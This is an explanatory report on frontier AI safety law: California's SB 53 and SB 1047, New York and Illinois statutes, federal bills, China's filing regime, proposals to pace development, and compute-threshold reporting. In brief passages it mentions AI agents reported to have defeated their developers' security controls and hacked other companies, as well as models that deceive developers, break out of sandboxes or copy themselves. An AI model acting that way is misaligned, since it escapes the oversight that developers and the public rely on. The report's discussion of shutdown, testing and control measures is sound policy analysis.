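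### A company that meets only one of the tests

A hypothetical start-up has raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It sold $120 million worth of services last year. It is a frontier developer because its model is above the compute threshold, but it is not a large frontier developer.

When the developer releases the model, it must publish the basic transparency report. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework, tell the public what its risk assessments found, or send the state anything about internal use. If it breaches the duties it does have, it faces no civil penalty under the act, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

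If the start-up's revenue grows to $600 million in 2026, it will become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. The full set of duties will then apply to the same model, even though the model will be no more dangerous than before.

SB 53's revenue test is a poor guide to danger and an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. A start-up with enough money to train a frontier model could surely pay a few people to write a framework. The vetoed SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold of $100 million, which comes closer to measuring a developer's resources. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually thereafter, whether to change the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced companies. The legislature also acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and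 that it might then need another law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how it replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

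Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit. All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The table's Illinois entries on incidents, internal use and recipients follow the engrossed bill, a version that legislators could still amend before sending it to the governor.

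| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Must describe the developer's approach to ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same topics | Must describe the developer's approach to the same topics |
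| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement filed with the state | Not required | Every two years, or sooner if the details change | Required from 1 January 2027 |
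| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make further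 rules, so New York can adjust its requirements without waiting for the legislature to pass another law. SB 53 gives California's emergency office little comparable authority.

The audit is the main addition in Illinois. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format,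 which would make developers easier to compare.

Lawyers disagree about whether these laws set a national standard. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. "National standard" seems the more accurate description. The states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics, so a company can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it everywhere.

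The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York allow a developer to meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard, if the state has found that standard at least as strict as its own. The engrossed Illinois bill would extend this option to the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore, without overriding the states, spare companies from sending similar reports to several offices.

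### A law that enforces the company's own promises

Critics object that SB 53 holds companies only to the promises they choose to make. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions", when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It rates the act against ten principles on a scale from 0 to 3. Transparency, security and cooperation each receive a 2, for partial alignment, and nothing scores higher. Safety and accountability are among the five that receive a 1, because the act doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model or require an independent audit. Data stewardship and explainability receive a 0. The analysis acknowledges that California's political process rejected SB 1047, which would have scored better on several principles.

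A company's framework might treat a model as dangerous only if it can create a new pandemic virus without any human help. If its latest model can't do that but can guide a competent biology student through most of the work, the company could release it, truthfully report that it is below the threshold, and probably still comply with the act. A competitor that has promised to test for much smaller amounts of help would become liable to a penalty if it skipped one of those tests to meet a launch date. A company that thinks only about its legal exposure will therefore prefer a vague and modest framework to a precise and demanding one. New York's requirement that frameworks go into detail should make vague frameworks riskier, but it doesn't discourage modest ones.

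Supporters reply that requiring a company to keep its promises is a real change. A developer that ignored a voluntary framework risked embarrassment and, at most, a claim that it had deceived its customers. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to "comply with" its framework breaks the law, even if it misled no one. The company in the example would also have to publish its absurd threshold, so customers, journalists and legislators could compare it with other companies' thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues expect such comparisons to set off a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible.

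Some of the low ratings are also for things the act never aimed to do. The data stewardship score, for instance, covers the origin and quality of training data and the rights of its owners. These have little to do with catastrophic risk, and California partly covers them in a separate law, AB 2013. The safety rating is a fairer criticism, but a ban on releasing dangerous models needs a reliable way to identify them, and the working group thought in 2025 that the science of testing could not yet provide one.

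The reply is much less convincing about weak promises than about broken ones. A company could also lower a standard one day, release a model the next and explain itself almost a month later, because it has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a related worry that companies will publish a great deal and change very little, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They answer that disclosure leads to accountability when there are clear standards for judging it and a plan for using the information. SB 53 provides for yearly reports on incidents and yearly advice on its definitions, but it doesn't require any official to read the frameworks and judge whether they are good enough. The Illinois audit only partly fills this gap, since the auditor's main task is to check whether the company did what the act and its own framework require. The company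 with the absurd threshold could pass if it had followed its framework.

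## The case for government standards, approval before release and limits on development

Under SB 53 and similar disclosure laws, a company can set an absurdly high threshold for danger, publish it, stay below it and still comply. People who want more than disclosure regard this as the laws' main flaw. The company that profits from a model also decides how much risk is acceptable, and no official can overrule it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to have the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". Their letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also calls for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff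 (2026) points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

Some who share this view would be content with official standards and inspectors. Others would require companies to get permission before they release a model, or even before they train one, and some want development to slow down or stop.

### From principles to permission

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from much the same uncertainty as supporters of disclosure. But they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they don't want developers to make the final decisions.

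Their proposal depends on the difference between a principle and a rule. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle. A rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities by following a specific official protocol. Rules give developers more certainty than principles do and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances.

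Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first make principles compulsory, have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. Under such a law, an official could tell the company with the absurd threshold that its framework wasn't good enough, without having to know how to write a better one. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at drafting detailed rules. That is plausible for containment, where an inspector can see that a sandbox has an open connection to the internet, but less plausible for alignment, where developers don't agree on what a good test would be.

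Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how oversight could gradually turn into a system of permission:

1. A company tells the government about a large training run before it starts.
2. As models become more dangerous, the company also submits a risk assessment. It might have to argue in a structured way that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants do, with evidence about the capabilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing.
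3. In time, the regulator has to approve the run. Belfield compares this to the approval that governments require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.
4. Once independent testers have examined the finished model, the regulator decides whether the company may release it. If the results aren't good enough, the regulator can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

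Belfield wants oversight to begin before training because people often discover what a model can do only after the run, when thieves could already steal it. He thinks the burden would be small, since in 2024 only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Governments could enforce the system by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse to take part.

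All of this depends on better models continuing to need more computing power. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let companies build dangerous models without huge data centres. Approval before training is also difficult because the regulator must judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It would have to rely on smaller models and the company's forecasts, so a careful regulator would need the power to decide on release as well.

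### SB 1047

California came close to adopting a mandatory safety standard in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some costly modifications of them. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

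Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

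SB 53's safety framework derives from this protocol, but SB 1047 also set a standard that the company couldn't choose for itself. It required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it barred them from releasing such a model or using it internally for anything beyond training, testing and compliance. A company could therefore have followed its own protocol fully and still broken the law if the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

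The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, wherever the developer controlled them. A company that had published its model's weights would have had to be able to stop its own copies, but not those that other people had downloaded. An earlier draft lacked this limit, which had alarmed open-source developers. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that depended on the model. As CSIS points out, the bill placed duties on compute providers and auditors too. A cloud company would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

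From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. No official would have had to approve a model before release. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation, but could have sought the largest penalties only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a company that spent $300 million on compute could have owed up to $30 million for a first violation.

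Wiener weakened the bill several times to win support. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on an early draft, describes a "limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous capabilities and predicts that most models just above the compute threshold would qualify. The final bill had no such exemption. But in August 2024 Wiener removed a proposed agency dedicated to frontier models, leaving a smaller board to approve regulations that updated the bill's definitions. After those changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

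Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it had too little evidence behind it and applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would hold a large model to the same strict standards whether the model was making critical decisions with sensitive data or doing something trivial.

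Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions from American policymakers. The objection about size is also weaker than it looks, because if small models can be dangerous, a state can pass another law for them, and leaving large ones unregulated protects nobody. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His point about use makes sense for software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the decision being made, but less sense for a model that can help design a pathogen, because a thief or a malicious customer can use it for that whatever the developer sells it for.

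The complaint about evidence was fairer in 2024, but it soon lost some force. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a law firm's commentary on the June 2025 report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, noted that companies were by then acknowledging higher risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy in their own documents. The veto left open the hard question of what "reasonable care" meant for a technology with no settled safety practices. Under the bill, a court would have had to decide, and developers would have learned the answer only after someone sued.

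In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the shutdown duty in Congress by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

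### California's second attempt

Two years after the veto, Newsom reopened the question himself. He signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026, after reports that AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. The order gave state officials until 16 November to advise him on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

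- requiring large developers to host independent verification organisations inside their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations;
- having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

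An independent verification organisation is an outside body that the state certifies to check AI models for safety. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed SB 813, which created this category, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. The order placed no new duties on developers but set dates for carrying out the new laws. Those dates show how long it takes to build such a system, as California has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations.

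The recommendations the Governor of California released on 18 November went further than the order. Besides state standards and independent testing, they would require verified protocols for shutting down models. They would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom is asking for the shutdown ability and mandatory outside checks that he rejected in 2024, plus two powers that SB 1047 didn't include. The cap would be the hardest part to write. If a company's models run every experiment and write all the code, but an employee clicks "approve" once a day, the successor was arguably built with human input. A useful law would have to say how much a person must understand and decide, and inspectors would need access to the company's internal work to verify compliance.

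Only the legislature can turn most of this into law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight on the first day of the new session in December. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

### Three federal bills

Federal proposals have moved in the same direction. The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) was to give Congress test data to guide later oversight. By December 2026, three competing proposals went further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override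 stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by withholding the approval that every release needs | The government, if a model is dangerous |
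| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Yes, as conditions of approval | No |
| What the government may cap | Growth in capabilities, or the inputs to development | No direct cap on the pace of development | No direct cap on the pace of development |
| Timetable | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | The July version gave officials 180 days to write the main rules |

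The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. Jacobs explains its purpose in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception". Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. CAISI, the government's existing testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They also think 18 months is too long to wait for most of the bill to take effect.

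The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would make prior approval a general requirement. This matters most when the regulator is slow or undecided. If officials can only block a model, it can go on sale before they finish examining it, while under a licensing system it has to wait for approval.

The FRONTIER Act began as a narrower version of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, called the July text "a visibility bill at heart", although that text already contained an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed and supervised private verifiers. The July bill would also have overridden state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Trahan's revised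 bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but she has lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier version.

These proposals have little time left in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Approval in practice in China

China already requires something close to approval before release, which it officially calls "filing". Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The company submits its documents to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration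 of China, whose national office reviews them. Officials can test the service and send an application back, so in practice a company needs their agreement to launch.

A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the company must show. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, inaccurate answers, infringement of other people's rights and content that undermines state power. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

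The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can evidently review hundreds of services without preventing companies from launching them. But reading a thousand answers is much easier than finding out whether a model will deceive its developer or break out of a sandbox. The pass marks apply to what a chatbot writes, and the standard has no test of containment or shutdown. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for a year without filing anything.

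Other governments can therefore learn more from China's system about how to administer approval than about how approval affects catastrophic risk. The system also weakens the argument that requiring approval would give China the lead, since Chinese companies already need clearance for their public products. The argument still has some force against requiring approval before training or internal use, which the Chinese measures don't do.

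### Slowing or stopping development

Release rules don't help if the dangerous step is building the model. A company could keep its best model off the market and use it to design a better one, then use that one to design another, with each generation arriving before anyone has properly understood the last. Some people therefore want governments to control the pace of development.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than asking for a pause. The signatories want governments to be able to slow development together, which they can't do today because no country can verify that another's companies have slowed down.

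Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would impose one. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

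The wait would give evaluators time to find faults before the model influenced its successor. Suppose a company would otherwise start using each new model immediately to develop the next, and produce a new generation every four months. A 90-day wait would stretch that cycle to as much as seven months, or less if staff continued the work with older models in the meantime. The company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a "much stronger" model. The rule would therefore have to apply to total progress since the last full evaluation, and evaluators would need to see how the company used its models internally.

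Amodei opposes a general pause, but Public Citizen and other nonprofits are seeking something closer to one. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

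The warnings are awkward for the companies but may not be enough to win the case. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, but these plaintiffs are mainly worried about a future catastrophe. A judge who agreed with them would also have to define which research must stop and when it could resume, without a regulator's technical staff.

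Public Citizen also signed the September letter to the Senate, which asks for standards, audits and freedom for the states as a minimum. The two requests are compatible if a halt is meant to last until adequate rules exist. But people in this camp disagree about whether any rules could be adequate. Belfield would let a company train a model if it first showed that the run was acceptably safe, and Amodei would let it continue after a wait. Someone who thinks no company can yet show this would reject every application under the same procedure.

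They also disagree about how much one country can do alone. California's proposed cap would apply to companies under the state's jurisdiction, and the federal bills would apply to those subject to American law. The employees' letter seeks an international arrangement. In the longer term, Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify national systems of regulation, backed by an agreement barring countries without certification from importing the most advanced chips. He expects this to take years or decades. That is a long time to wait if models can soon design their successors, so supporters of domestic limits can reasonably argue for starting at home even if some development moves abroad.

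### Error, delay and capture

A regulator that can block models will sometimes block safe ones. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. Over ten years it would stop nine dangerous models and let one through, but it would also block 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. The system would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about twice as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is easy to believe when the danger is a pandemic.

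The case for approval before release depends on how well the available tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If the tests caught only 10% of dangerous models and also failed 10% of safe ones, the regulator would do no better than picking models at random, and the public might trust a meaningless approval. Newsom's worry about false security applies more strongly here than it did to SB 1047, which never offered official approval. An emergency power depends less on tests, because officials can act on evidence that a particular model is already misbehaving.

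How long mandatory testing delays a release depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI testing before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. If two teams each needed 45 days per model, they could examine about 16 models a year. If there were 20 to review, four would be released untested under that proposal, whereas under a licensing law they would wait in a growing queue. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

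Requiring approval by law could in some ways make delays easier for companies to tolerate. When the Trump administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, neither company could point to a published test or a deadline. A statute could provide both, as well as a right of appeal. But the statute would be harder to abandon if it worked badly, and a company with a model that helps defenders find software flaws would have to wait too.

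A licensing law with a low threshold could lead to the regulatory capture that David Sacks warns about, since a start-up can't afford to keep an expensive model idle for months. Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. In his November plan, Amodei asked for considerably more, including the power to block training.

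Lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing a regulator that can approve models than an office that collects reports. The regulator would oversee a handful of very rich companies, hire many of its experts from them and lose some of those experts back to them at much higher salaries. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by requiring the regulator to publish its standards and the reasons for each decision, paying technical staff well and limiting how soon they may join a company they have inspected. But an office that only receives reports can be captured too, and under SB 53 companies set their own thresholds even without capturing it.

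## Can training-run reports find the models that matter?

An office has to know who is building frontier models before it can inspect or license them. Belfield points out that, until recently, governments usually learned about a new model when the company announced it. ChatGPT surprised much of Washington in 2022. When the Biden administration was preparing to require companies to report large training runs, an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review described the purpose as advance warning of the next breakthrough.

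With a few months' warning, officials can arrange for testers and check the developer's security before the finished weights exist and can be stolen. The reports also give the government a list of companies with further obligations, such as a safety framework or an audit. Inspectors can also check what a company reports. If it declares that it used 40,000 chips at one site for three months, they can compare that with the site's electricity bills and the company's computer logs.

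Lawmakers base the duty to report on training compute because a company must plan and pay for it in advance.

### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

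Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. That figure is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

N should include only the parameters that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 18 times too high.

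A developer can also estimate a run's total operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, might achieve 40% of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in less than three days.

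Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold, as the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Its range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether that model passed the American threshold. A duty to report would settle such cases with almost no extra work, because the developer already has the figures.

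### The American rule and its repeal

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a sufficiently large model. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected them, who held the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance existed, those results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real events, or copy itself.

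The order set three thresholds, which Commerce could later revise:

- 10^26 operations for models in general;
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with fast connections between its machines.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because a model that helps design a virus can be far smaller than a chatbot. A hundred of the chips in the example above would reach it in 29 days. Many universities and start-ups can afford that, so officials would have had much more trouble finding unreported runs. The cluster threshold corresponds to 100,000 of the same chips. Owners had to report the location and capacity of such a cluster even if they did not plan to train anything on it.

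The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to Lawfare, President Biden relied on the act's information-gathering powers, not its much stronger powers of compulsion. Commerce could therefore ask a company how it protected its weights, but could not use the reporting rule to demand better protection.

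Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system, set out in the Federal Register (2024):

1. Each quarter, a company tells Commerce about any run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it has under way or plans within six months.
2. Commerce sends detailed questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
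3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

Commerce estimated that complying would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A rule like this gives little reason to fear that regulation will crush start-ups.

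The timetable was a bigger problem. A company that filed its notice on 15 April, decided on a new run on 20 April and trained for the whole of May could wait until 15 July to report it, six weeks after the model was finished. Requiring companies to give notice before starting any large run would close this gap.

The wording also left some doubt about whether to count separate rounds of training together. The executive order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to a "training run" of that size. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 4 × 10^25 for later rounds. The total is above the threshold, but the developer could argue that it had done two smaller runs. The proposal did define training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, which would have helped Commerce to answer that argument. The proposal also dropped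 the order's condition that all the machines in a cluster be in a single data centre, which made it broader in that respect.

The reporting system never started. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal that November, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

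The public knows very little about what companies reported in the meantime. The White House announced in a January 2024 fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project, that officials had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such material unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. In *AI disclosures*, Holmes published a records request for the companies' reports that was still awaiting a response in March 2025.

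The timing makes the experiment even harder to judge. In September 2024, Commerce thought its threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The first model to pass it, by Epoch AI's estimates, was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the repeal. Any warning the government received would have been about models still in preparation, and nobody has published evidence that officials acted on one.

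The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 measure dangerous abilities much more directly than compute does. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so the tests give less warning. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. A test of cyber abilities would also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology.

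### The European and South Korean rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to do harm on a large scale, if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the duty can arise before training has finished, or even started. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to notify it.

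A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is an exception and, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. For example, a company whose training run went badly might submit test results showing that the model performs no better than others trained with a tenth of the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider can ask for another assessment after six months.

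The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may consider the model's abilities, training data and number of users. A badly placed threshold therefore matters less under the European rule than it did under the American one. But nobody has to notify the Commission of a model below 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to find the dangerous ones some other way, probably after release.

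South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further conditions. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. They don't have to announce a training run beforehand, so the threshold gives the government little warning.

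| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | When the government hears of a run | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | At the planning stage | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce proposal | 10^26, with a separate survey for biological models | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will | In force |
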